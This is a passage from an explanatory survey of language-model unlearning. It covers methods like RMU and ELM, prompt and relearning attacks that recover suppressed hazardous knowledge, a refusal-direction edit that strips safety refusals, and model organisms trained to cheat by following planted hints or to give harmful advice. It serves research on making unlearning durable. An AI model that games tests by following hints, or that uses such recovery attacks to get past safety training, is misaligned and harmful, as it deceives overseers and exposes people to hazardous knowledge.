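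RMU's forget loss has a definite minimum, so minimizing it doesn't push the model indefinitely as gradient ascent does. The loss also doesn't penalize any particular answer, but it doesn't specify what the model should write instead. *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* proves that the steering lowers the model's confidence in its next token, which leads to wrong or nonsensical replies. The paper also finds that training fails to converge when the original activations are longer than $c$, which makes RMU less effective in middle and late layers. A variant, Adaptive RMU, therefore makes the target's length proportional to that of the original activations.

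The first version of the method, called CUT, steered towards the difference between the activations for "you are a novice" and "you are an expert" prompts, rather than in a random direction. The team replaced it in April 2024 with the simpler RMU, which performed similarly, according to project notes copied on ecosyste.ms. The table gives the early results for Zephyr-7B, with RMU's figures from the model card *Zephyr RMU*.

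| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before CUT | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% |
| Before RMU | 63.7% | 44.0% | 58.1% |
| After RMU | 31.2% | 28.2% | 57.1% |

CUT's results were strong for 2024. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the ascent-based method of Yao and colleagues left biosecurity accuracy at 59.5% and cut MMLU accuracy to 45.2%. CUT's average loss across MMLU's many subjects was small, but its losses in virology and computer security were large.

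### A model trained to imitate a novice

Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, criticise RMU for having no clear target for the model's behaviour. Their method, Erasure of Language Memory (ELM), computes one from the model itself. For each next token $v$ in the forget text, they take the original model's probability $P(v)$ and its probabilities when a prompt presents the text as the work of a novice or of an expert. The target is

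$$P_{\text{target}}(v) \propto P(v)\left(\frac{P(v \mid \text{novice})}{P(v \mid \text{expert})}\right)^{\eta},$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the change. Suppose the next word is either a correct technical term or a vague one, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The expert prompt makes them 0.8 and 0.2, and the novice prompt 0.3 and 0.7. With $\eta = 1$, the target probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86. The technical term is now less likely than under the novice prompt, so a large $\eta$ could in principle push correct answers below the level of a truly ignorant model.

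Training moves the model towards this target on the forget set and towards its original predictions on the retain set. Small models also need a third loss, which trains them on continuations generated from the target distribution to keep their replies fluent. Training changes only low-rank adapters, which are small matrices added to the early layers.

On Zephyr-7B, ELM and RMU had almost the same biosecurity scores, 29.7% and 30.5%, but their replies to hazardous questions differed more in fluency. Gandikota and colleagues measured the perplexity of the replies with a separate model and got 6.0 for the original model, 10.9 for ELM and 24.8 for RMU. Fluent replies were not always sensible, and ELM's reply to a question about the genomes of two virus families included the text "maybe alphaviruses are alpha dominant".

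ELM and RMU both produced unusually large or small activations in the early layers when the model read forget text. The activations returned to normal by the middle layers with ELM but stayed abnormal through the final layer with RMU, which may explain RMU's poorer prose.

### Wrong formats and irrelevant text

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tested whether such scores hold when the prompt changes. Their main model was again Zephyr-7B, which answered 66.5% of the biosecurity questions correctly before unlearning and about 30% after either RMU or ELM. They counted an answer as correctly formatted only if the model's next token was A, B, C or D. They scored any other reply as 25%, the expected accuracy of a random guess.

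The RMU and ELM models both scored about 30%, but in different ways. Only 40% of the RMU model's answers had the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. The other 60% were given the guessing score of 25%, which makes the overall score $0.4 \times 40 + 0.6 \times 25 = 31\%$. If both groups of questions were equally easy before unlearning, the badly formatted answers account for about 25 of the 35 points that the score fell under RMU. With ELM, 90% of answers had the right format, but the model still got only about 30% right.

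Because a badly formatted reply could hide a correct answer, Jang and colleagues also ignored the reply and took whichever of the four letters had the highest probability. Accuracy was much the same, so the format was probably not hiding many correct answers. But letter probabilities can also mislead. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports that a small Gemma model chose option A for 62% of the questions after RMU, compared with 25% before. A model with such a strong preference for one letter will score close to chance regardless of what it knows.

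The researchers then reworded the questions, translated them, or put irrelevant text in front of them. One kind of irrelevant text raised the ELM model's accuracy to 57.3%, about three-quarters of the way back to the original score. None of these changes had a comparable effect on RMU or the six other methods they tested. Four of those six had also lost general ability, which may be why the prompts recovered so little.

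They also trained linear probes, which are small classifiers that predict the right option from the activations at one layer. After RMU, the probes detected no meaningful information at any layer, as Li and colleagues had found for CUT. For ELM, adding the irrelevant text made the probes accurate again. ELM had therefore masked the knowledge. The model's weights still held it, but the model seldom used it when the question came in its usual form.

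The probes are weaker evidence that RMU removed anything. A linear probe can miss information stored in a more complicated form, and RMU deliberately scrambles the activations that the probe reads. In *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) found that cancelling a single direction in the activations recovered a significant part of the knowledge. Brief further training also recovers much of it.

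### Can such tests settle the question?

*Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* argues that many reported recoveries prove less than they seem to. Its first reason is that the result can depend on how answers are scored. When the researchers put a prefix found by automated search in front of the biosecurity questions, an unlearned model scored 53.9% by letter probability but only 26.3% by the answers it wrote out. The knowledge had therefore come back only by the first measure.

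The second reason is that a test can supply information. A prefix of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, while the answers to 55% of some 1,300 four-option questions need only about 1,430. The researchers also found a prefix that raised the score of a Llama model, which had undergone no unlearning, from 39.9% to 53.8%. Training can leak information in a similar way. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, which was released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of TOFU's invented authors. It then scored better on questions about the others, although its training had included nothing about them.

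The bit count shows only what is possible. In earlier recovery tests, researchers searched for a prefix using fewer than ten questions, so the search had no direct access to the other answers. In the Llama experiment, this limit did not apply because the researchers searched with a copy of the model that they had first trained to memorise the test questions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a prefix can carry answers, but it can't reliably tell us how often this happens.

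The second objection mostly doesn't apply to Jang and colleagues' result for ELM. Their irrelevant text contained no biology and wasn't found by searching for text that raised the score, so the model could hardly have learned the answers to hundreds of questions from it. The first objection does apply, because both of their scores depend on which option letter the model chose. We can't tell from these scores how well the ELM model would explain the same facts in its own words.

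The objection also weakens claims of success, since a low score in one format is weak evidence of low scores in others. One of the paper's tests searched for short prompts that made a model write out the right answer. On biosecurity questions, RMU lowered the search's success rate, but NPO tended to raise it above the original model's. The researchers recommend that evaluators report results in several formats and limit how much information a test may give the model.

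### Side effects of a meaningful direction

RMU's target direction is random, so it should have little to do with any concept the model uses. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a direction that represents a concept. To find this direction, they trained a classifier to distinguish the model's activations on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as true and false answers, and used the classifier's weights. They then trained the model to add a multiple of the direction to its activations on the forget set, with the usual retain loss.

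The hazardous knowledge scores fell about as far as with a random direction, but the model's behaviour on unrelated tasks changed as well.

| Model and task | Before | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, truthful answers chosen | 39.0% | 38.4% | 44.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, negative reviews recognised | 82.5% | 77.1% | 43.9% |
| Zephyr-7B, harmless requests refused | 8.6% | 9.6% | 37.5% |
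| Llama-3-8B, harmless requests refused | 3.8% | 4.8% | 100% |

In the last row, adding the refusal direction to the activations made Llama-3-8B refuse every harmless request in the test but lowered its MMLU score only from 63.8% to 62.5%, so the usual measures can miss a large change in behavior. Removing the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%. An unlearning method could therefore damage a model's safety training while appearing to make it safer on WMDP.

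Some side effects are useful. The truthfulness direction made answers more truthful, and ReVa, described earlier, uses the same principle to steer towards refusal. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only hide what they target.

They also prove that a random direction is unlikely to resemble a given concept. For a direction drawn uniformly at random in $d$ dimensions, the chance that its overlap with a concept direction exceeds $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-(d-1)\epsilon^2/2}$. With 4,096 dimensions, the chance of an overlap above 0.1 is less than three in a billion. The original RMU direction has only positive entries, so the proof does not strictly cover it. A small overlap also does not guarantee harmless results. After one run with a random direction, Mistral-7B classified 93.2% of positive film reviews as neither positive nor negative.

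In a further experiment, drawing a new direction at every step left Zephyr-7B's average WMDP score at 53.1%, compared with 54.4% before training and 26.5% with a fixed direction. The direction must stay fixed because changing random targets cancel out on average, so the model does best by leaving its activations almost unchanged.

### Stress tests of five methods

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, August 2026) added two measurements to WMDP. The first is the highest accuracy that any of three automated prompt attacks achieves. The second is accuracy on 100 safe questions per subject that resemble the hazardous ones. The paper tested RMU, ELM, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad, which removes the part of each forgetting step that would interfere with the retain set. The table gives the biosecurity results for Llama-3-8B.

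| Method | Plain questions | Strongest attack | MMLU | Safe, similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.1% | – | 60.1% | 100% |
| RMU | 25.0% | 28.1% | 40.2% | 26% |
| ELM | 33.2% | 49.1% | 53.9% | 48% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 54.2% | 49.0% | 36% |
| SimNPO | 26.1% | 60.1% | 37.1% | 29% |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4% | 62.5% | 53.8% | 38% |

RMU and SimNPO look equally good on plain questions, but the strongest attack more than doubled SimNPO's score and barely changed RMU's. RMU may have resisted the attack partly because the model collapsed, since it also lost 20 points on MMLU and scored no better than chance on the safe questions. On Zephyr-7B, where RMU lowered MMLU by only one point, the strongest attack raised RMU's score from 31.7% to 36.4%, still the lowest of the five. However, accuracy on the safe questions fell from 98% to 47%.

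The safe questions have weaknesses. GPT-5.2 wrote them, and only language models checked the biology set. The original models answered nearly all of them correctly, so they are probably much easier than the expert-level questions the researchers wanted. If anything, this makes the losses more serious, because the unlearned models were failing on easy, harmless biology.

The attack scores may partly reflect information that the attacks themselves added. The researchers discarded one attack method because its prompts leaked clues to the answers, but they did not report results for the same attacks on the original models. They did report results for the original models in a simpler test, in which they placed solved example questions before each hazardous one. For Zephyr-7B with ELM, the results depended on where the examples came from.

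| Source of the examples | Original model | After ELM |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 65.9% | 26.6% |
| Hazardous questions | 65.0% | 39.7% |
| Safe, similar questions | 64.2% | 47.1% |
| School and college biology | 63.6% | 55.8% |

The examples about hazardous topics helped least, though they should have helped most if the examples worked by teaching the model biosecurity. None of the examples improved the original model. Together with Jang and colleagues' result, this is strong evidence that ELM had masked the knowledge in Zephyr-7B. Safe examples also raised the unlearned model's score on the safe questions from 28% to 93%, which means that much of the apparent collateral damage was masking too. The effect was far smaller on Llama-3-8B, where the best set of examples raised the unlearned model's score on hazardous questions only from 33.2% to 39.1%.

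The same examples did not help the other four methods on either model. On the safe questions, most of those models scored exactly 25%, the score a model would get by always choosing the same letter if the correct letters were evenly spread. Their failure to recover may therefore reflect how they answer multiple-choice questions more than what they know. Plain accuracy is still commonly used. In November 2026, *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) compared a new method with RMU by their scores on WMDP and MMLU.

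## Retraining that brings the target back

A relearning test trains the unlearned model a little further, which changes its weights, whereas a prompt can only use the weights as they are. Anyone can do this training on a model whose weights are public, and customers can do it on a closed model if its developer sells fine-tuning. Adapting an unlearned model to another task can also bring the target back by accident.

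### Separating recovery from teaching

Retraining a model on the facts it was meant to forget can teach it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by splitting the forget set. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, had the model unlearn all of them, then retrained it on some and tested it on the rest. One of their datasets contains questions about the years of twentieth-century events. Learning the year of one event doesn't help to date another, so a model that has lost the dates should still be guessing on the held-out events. If its accuracy on those events jumps, the answers were probably still in the weights.

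*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Deeb and Roger measured recovery rates above 88% for leading unlearning methods. Xiao and colleagues repeated the design with Llama-3.1-8B, retraining the unlearned model on 80% of the forget set and testing it on the other 20%. Representation misdirection (RMU), which scrambles activations on the target, lowered accuracy on the dates from 68.4% to 33.0%. Relearning raised it to 64.3% on dates held out of the retraining data. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 57.6% to 28.7% after unlearning and rose to 54.6% after relearning.

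A 25% baseline may be too low for the held-out score, because training on multiple-choice questions can teach test-taking habits as well as restore facts. Giving the same training to a control model that never learned the target would show how much those habits add to the score.

*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* suggests why training on some forgotten facts would bring back others. An unlearning method may add a single mechanism, an inhibitor, that suppresses the whole forget set, and training on any part of the set then removes the inhibitor. The paper demonstrates the effect in a 145-weight classifier trained to recognise clusters of points on a plane. After the classifier unlearned two groups of clusters, A and B, its accuracy on A was 2%. Relearning B alone raised accuracy on A to 93%. The effect was much weaker when the groups occupied clearly separate regions, so a shared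 inhibitor may matter most when the forgotten examples resemble one another.

### Recovery from harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, tested how little the relearning data needs to contain. They used gradient ascent to make the small model Phi-1.5 unlearn ten TOFU authors, and tested it on one book by each. None of the relearning data mentioned those books. When asked to complete a list of one author's famous books, the unlearned model gave "Tensor Law". After relearning, it gave the right title, "Le Petit Sultan".

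A second experiment used Harry Potter material for relearning, with every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" removed, and then tested the model on questions whose answer was her name. In both experiments, relearning recovered the missing names in more than 70% of attempts if the unlearning had been light. Longer unlearning made recovery harder. More relearning didn't always help, and on TOFU the success rate fell after about 40 relearning steps.

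The book titles are better evidence than Hermione Granger's name. She is so famous that her name must have appeared many times in the original training data of Llama-2, the model in the second experiment. A model that had never trained on the researchers' Harry Potter material would therefore be able to produce her name too.

For WMDP, Hu and colleagues retrained using only public background material. They picked 15 questions, found online articles on the same subjects, and had a GPT model write paragraphs of general knowledge that answered none of the test questions directly. They then asked 70 questions without showing the answer options, and another model scored the replies. In one example, Zephyr-7B scored 8 before unlearning, 1 after it, and 8 after relearning from two articles. The score measures relevance, not correctness. The unlearned model's reply was also garbled, so some of the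 rise must reflect restored fluency.

These results suggest that relearning works because the new text shares a topic with the target. BLUR, a relearning benchmark, had reached that conclusion by comparing text of high, medium and low relevance. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found two flaws in the comparison. The datasets differed in size, so one pass through each gave some models more updates than others. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so the ranking of the texts depended on when recovery was measured.

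When Yoon and colleagues retrained on every dataset for the same number of steps and counted the best result from each, relevant text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, recovered about as much as descriptions of the characters. The test measured word overlap with the original model's answers, so scores may have risen partly because the model was writing normal sentences again.

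Their main experiment separates topic from sentence form. They unlearned ten TOFU authors from Llama-2-7B and took as the target only the questions that ask for an author's full name, given details such as a birthplace and date of birth. One relearning set contained all the other questions about the same authors. The other asked for full names in the same form, but about authors the model was supposed to remember. They measured similarity of form as

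$$\text{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

where $d$ is the number of single-character edits that turn one sentence into the other. The average similarity to the target was 0.45 for the name questions and 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

Relearning from the name questions recovered more of the target than relearning from questions about the same authors, for all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the questions about the same authors recovered nothing, while the name questions, which share the target's form, needed only a few updates to recover it. SCRUB, a method that trains the model to disagree with a frozen copy on the forget set, hid the names soonest, but relearning from the name questions restored them completely. The questions about the same authors often contained the names the model had to produce, so training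 on the names themselves restored less than training on the sentence pattern in which the model used to give them.

This fits the idea that unlearning attaches an inhibitor to a way of answering. If most forgotten answers begin "The author's full name is", unlearning can lower its loss by disrupting that opening, and any text that restores the opening may also restore the rest of the answer. Yoon and colleagues therefore propose paraphrasing the forget set in many forms before unlearning. They report that this suppresses relearning, speeds up forgetting and does less damage to general ability. However, TOFU's questions are unusually uniform, so sentence form may matter less for a forget set of varied documents.

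### Four outcomes and a reversible collapse

*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) classifies results by whether the model keeps its performance on the retain set after unlearning and whether relearning restores its performance on the forget set.

| | Relearning restores the target | Relearning does not restore it |
|---|---|---|
| Retained performance survives | Masking | The goal of unlearning |
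| Retained performance collapses | Reversible collapse | Permanent collapse |

They applied six main methods to Yi-6B, an open model with six billion weights, to make it forget scientific abstracts and computer code. A single unlearning request usually led to masking. A long series could cause either kind of collapse, depending on the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The next table gives the results of gradient ascent after 100 requests. The original model's accuracy was 78.9% on the forget set and 65.5% on the retain set.

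| Learning rate | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned | Activation shift before relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% | 9.6 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% | 11.5 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% | 133.2 |

The accuracy scores after unlearning are a poor predictor of which models will recover, and the last column is a better one. Xu and colleagues calculate the values in that column using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activations vary most. They measure how far the average activation has moved in the plane of the top two directions, then average over all layers.

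Xu and colleagues also measured centred kernel alignment and Fisher information. Centred kernel alignment compares how two models arrange the same inputs internally, and is close to 1 if the arrangements match. Fisher information uses the average squared gradient to estimate how sensitive the predictions are to each weight. After a single request, alignment was close to 1 in every layer. In permanent collapse, alignment stayed low even after relearning, and the predictions remained insensitive to many weights. Their explanation is that a small change near the output can ruin a model's answers while leaving most of its internal processing intact, whereas larger changes build up across layers until brief training can no longer repair them.

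A model that withstands every prompt in a test because it has collapsed can still be easy to repair, so relearning tests are necessary. Yi-6B, one of the collapsed models, had zero accuracy on the forget set after 100 unlearning requests at a learning rate of 0.000006. Rephrased prompts, a jailbreak prefix, five worked examples and compressing the weights to four bits each left its accuracy at 0.03% or below. Relearning on the forget set brought it back to 78.2%.

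The source of the relearning data affected the speed of recovery.

| Relearning data, as a share of the forget set's size | From the forget set | From the retain set | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67.3% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| 30% | 75.8% | 11.2% | 6.5% |
| 60% | 77.1% | 45.2% | 38.8% |
| 100% | 79.2% | 75.9% | 65.7% |

It is less clear how much of this is recovery of the target. The collapsed model had also lost nearly all its accuracy on retained text, so relearning first had to restore its general ability to handle text. That could explain much of the 65.7% score from unrelated data. Xu and colleagues did not compare these scores with those of a retrained reference model.

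Relearning on the forget set itself also makes it hard to separate recovered knowledge from newly taught knowledge. In several runs, accuracy ended as much as 4.9 points above its original level. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning followed by relearning can improve a model's representations, but a simpler explanation is that the model had just received extra training on the text used to test it.

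Xu and colleagues came closest to the goal with WAGLE, which updates only the weights that matter most for the forget set. Combined with gradient ascent and a retain loss, it lowered Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set to 27.8%, and relearning from unrelated text raised this only to 31.5%. However, accuracy on the retain set fell by 14 points, and they call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible". Unrelated text is also a weak test, because in their main experiments with other methods, a tenth of the forget set was enough to restore performance.

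### Broken models that seem to resist

A model that regains nothing in a relearning test may have lost the target, or it may be too damaged to recover. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) show how often damage is the explanation in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*. They unlearned hazardous knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B with 12 methods, then trained 11 of the resulting models on the same 50 documents from the forget set. In the table, "general" means accuracy on MMLU subjects unrelated to the target, and the gain is averaged over biosecurity and cybersecurity questions.

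| Method | Biosecurity, unlearned | Biosecurity, relearned | General, unlearned | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.8% | – | 65.7% | – |
| Adaptive RMU | 26.9% | 68.7% | 61.4% | 0.30 |
| RMU | 32.9% | 69.4% | 64.7% | 0.27 |
| SimNPO | 50.2% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 0.17 |
| NPO | 52.9% | 69.4% | 62.9% | 0.16 |
| DPO | 64.1% | 69.8% | 64.1% | 0.06 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% | 0.00 |
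| Gradient ascent | 24.7% | 24.7% | 26.8% | 0.00 |

RMU held up well against prompts in earlier experiments, but retraining on 50 documents restored almost everything it had suppressed. The average gain from retraining is a poor way to rank the methods. DPO's gain was small, for example, but it had removed little to begin with. All five methods that left the model working ended within about a point of the original biosecurity score. Gradient ascent and gradient difference seemed to resist completely, but they had reduced the model's general accuracy to close to guessing before retraining began.

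The models might have learned some answers from the documents themselves. The same training raised scores by less than 0.01 for models that three other methods had barely changed. This is only a partial control, because those models had little left to learn from the documents. Even so, 50 documents seem unlikely to teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions from scratch.

The outcome also varied by model. On Zephyr-7B, gradient ascent had reduced both hazardous and general accuracy to about chance, yet relearning raised accuracy on the hazardous questions by 0.17. This looks like the reversible collapse Xu and colleagues found. On Qwen3-32B, most methods left hazardous knowledge intact, so their near-zero gains don't show whether those methods resist relearning.

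Ataee and Triantafillou also measured how much unlearning changed the Fisher information on three kinds of text: the target, related material to keep, and general text. On Llama-3.1-8B, a large change on the target with little change on general text was associated with strong recovery, while large changes on general text were associated with collapse. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the change on the target and recovery was 0.65. This estimate is rough because there are so few models, and part of the correlation may arise because methods that suppress more of the target leave more to recover.

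### Repairs to the objective

Several methods are designed to make unlearning survive further training. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025) added sharpness-aware minimization to NPO. It favours weights at which small changes, such as a few relearning steps, do little to restore the target. Xiao and colleagues found that it sometimes reduced recovery slightly, but often reduced general ability too.

Tamper-resistant training simulates fine-tuning attacks during unlearning and adjusts the weights so that the target stays weak afterwards. The protection may not extend to attacks unlike the simulated ones. *Layered Unlearning* cites a 2024 evaluation by Che and colleagues as evidence that no defence of this kind has consistently withstood relearning.

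Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) developed weight-space regularization on image classifiers, where training on the retain set alone could bring back forgotten examples. The method controls where the unlearned weights end up relative to the original ones, so that further training is less likely to lead back to them. Distance from the original model is not enough, though. The Yi-6B model whose activations moved furthest resisted relearning only because it had permanently collapsed.

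Layered unlearning tries to create several inhibitors instead of one. The developer divides the forget set into parts, say A, B and C. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, the second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the third unlearns all three. If each stage adds its own inhibitor, relearning C should remove only the last one and leave A and B suppressed. The table gives Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP questions outside the part used for relearning.

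| Relearned part, tested part | RMU | Layered RMU | RMU, raw text | Layered RMU, raw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, then A | 43% | 26% | 50% | 36% |
| B, then A | 41% | 31% | 48% | 44% |
| A, then B | 41% | 40% | 45% | 49% |
| A, then C | 45% | 50% | 49% | 54% |

The first two columns of scores are for relearning from multiple-choice questions, and the last two are for relearning from ordinary documents. Layering protected A well when the new training used questions about C. It didn't protect C when the new training used questions about A, because relearning A removes every inhibitor. A developer can't choose which part an attacker will have. Training on documents also undid much of the benefit. Layered SimNPO protected both A and C, but less strongly. The method takes more computation than ordinary unlearning and needs careful tuning at every stage. The number of pairs of parts that the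 model must tell apart also grows quickly as the developer adds parts.

Xiao and colleagues start from a different account of why relearning is easy. Most of the variation in a model's activations lies along a few dominant directions, and they found that ordinary unlearning changes mainly those. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of the change along dominant directions, but much less along the many minor ones. In a simplified linear model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction $k$ is about

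$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along that direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. Suppose one direction has 100 times the variance of another. By the time relearning has reversed 95% of the change along the first, it has reversed only about 3% along the second. The derivation assumes that the relearning text has the same dominant directions as the forget set.

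Their method, minor component unlearning, removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the forget loss, so that training acts mainly on the minor ones. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of certain layers on forget text as unlike the original outputs as possible. They also combined it with collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), an existing technique that removes dominant directions from the gradient. These are the results for cybersecurity questions.

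| Method | Unlearned | Relearned | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6% | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU, minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% | 55.8% | 61.8% |
| MLP Breaking, minor components | 26.0% | 52.0% | 60.4% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR, minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The last row is the strongest result among these repairs because the model kept nearly all its general ability and relearning raised its score by only 5.7 points. But most of the improvement came from CIR, and minor component unlearning on its own lowered the score after relearning by less than four points. Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores before and after relearning, which fell from 17.0 to 5.7 points when they added their method to CIR. About half of that fall came from a higher score before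 relearning.

How well the method works also depends on how many dominant directions the developer removes. On biosecurity questions, accuracy after relearning was 36.7% when two were removed, worse than the 29.7% with CIR alone, and 24.3% when four were removed. Xiao and colleagues left attacks through prompts and compressed weights for future work.

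## Suppressing cheating, harmful advice and refusals

To compare ways of unlearning a habit rather than a fact, researchers use a model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to misbehave in a known way. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds two model organisms and tries gradient ascent, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on each. It measures how much misbehaviour remains, how much returns after further training, and how well the model still answers ordinary questions.

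### Two models trained to misbehave

One model organism cheats by following planted hints to wrong answers. The researchers took 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam with up to ten options per question, and added a hint pointing to a wrong option before 80% of them. Some hints attributed the answer to a professor, and others imitated grading code, a data file or a system note. Each training answer begins with sensible reasoning, then mentions the hint and ends with the planted option. The researchers fine-tuned two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, on these answers.

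They then gave each model 200 new questions, both with and without a hint, and calculated

$$\text{exploit rate} = \frac{\text{questions right without the hint, planted option with it}}{\text{questions right without the hint}}.$$

This leaves out questions that the model would have got wrong anyway. Training to cheat raised the exploit rate from 26.1% to 70.3% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 19.8% to 71.9% for Qwen3-4B. Both models therefore followed some of the hints before this training.

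For the other organism, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20B on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, such as suggesting expired medicines to a bored user. This is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave broadly. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that reinforcement learning can also cause it when it rewards inaccurate answers. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* attributes the spread to general misbehaviour being a more stable and efficient solution for a model to learn than misbehaviour confined to the training topic.

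To measure misalignment, He and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of eight open questions. GPT-4o-mini scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with human values, and answers scoring below 30 counted as misaligned. The insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time.

### Gradient ascent on the cheating answers

The table shows accuracy and exploit rates for the cheating models. Figures for the suppression methods are averages over three runs with different random seeds.

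| | GPT-OSS-20B, no hint | Hint | Exploit rate | Qwen3-4B, no hint | Hint | Exploit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.5% | 43.0% | 26.1% | 53.8% | 42.9% | 19.8% |
| Trained to cheat | 45.5% | 14.0% | 70.3% | 46.8% | 9.7% | 71.9% |
| Gradient ascent | 56.8% | 31.8% | 44.7% | 39.5% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Supervised | 57.2% | 51.1% | 5.9% | 47.4% | 45.6% | 3.9% |
| GRPO | 56.1% | 50.8% | 6.6% | 25.1% | 1.3% | 74.8% |
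| GRPO after warm-up | 56.0% | 48.6% | 7.2% | 40.8% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| PEARL | 58.7% | 55.4% | 2.0% | 49.7% | 48.1% | 1.6% |

Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on 1,000 other hinted questions, each paired with sound reasoning and the right answer. Gradient ascent raised the loss on 500 of the cheating answers and used a retain loss on questions without hints.

On Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent produced the lowest exploit rate in the table, but the model got only 0.7% of hinted questions right. Random guessing would score at least 10%, so the model was probably giving no usable answer most of the time. It still scored 39.5% without hints, so the damage was mostly confined to hinted prompts. Because the retain set had no hinted questions, a model could satisfy both parts of the objective by breaking down whenever a prompt contained a hint. Yao and colleagues found a similar shortcut when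 their forget and retain sets differed in format.

On GPT-OSS-20B, gradient ascent left the exploit rate at 44.7%, well above the original model's. Ascent lowers the probability of the whole cheating answer, though most of it is ordinary reasoning and only a few sentences concern the hint. The settings may also have been too gentle, since the learning rate was a quarter of the one for supervised fine-tuning. He and colleagues report that ascent made the model's replies incoherent, although the model's accuracy without hints shows little sign of this.

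### Groups of answers that all fail

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning that doesn't need written model answers. For each question the model writes several answers, called rollouts, and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. In this experiment there were four rollouts per question. The right answer earned +1, the planted answer −1 and anything else −0.2. GRPO then compares each reward $r_i$ with the group's mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$:

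$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training makes a rollout more likely if its advantage $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is set to zero and the question has no effect on the model. GRPO can therefore learn only from questions whose rollouts earn different rewards, as *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out. Even in ordinary mathematics training, *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found this problem in 28 to 45% of batches.

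A model that nearly always cheats is a bad starting point for this method. The cheating Qwen3-4B got 9.7% of hinted questions right. If each rollout had that chance of being right, about two-thirds of the groups of four would contain no right answer to reinforce. After GRPO, this model's exploit rate was 74.8%, compared with 71.9% before. A warm-up of one pass of supervised fine-tuning on correct answers gave GRPO some good rollouts to reinforce, and the exploit rate then fell to 1.3%. However, accuracy without hints was lower than after supervised fine-tuning alone (40.8% against 47.4%).

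The cheating was about as strong after GRPO as before, so the result is better described as entrenchment than as worsening. The rate rose from 71.9% to 74.8%, but this is small compared with the standard deviation of 9.5 points across the three seeds. The rate also covers only about 50 questions per run, because the damaged model got few right without a hint.

The lack of useful signal is also an incomplete explanation. GPT-OSS-20B started with a similar exploit rate and got only 14.0% of hinted questions right, yet GRPO worked on it without a warm-up. Groups with zero advantages don't change the weights, so the drop in Qwen3-4B's accuracy without hints, from 46.8% to 25.1%, must have come from groups with nonzero advantages.

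The scoring rule may have contributed, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the difference between a good exception and a bad one, as the table shows.

| Four rollouts | Advantages |
|---|---|
| Four planted answers | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Three planted, one right | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
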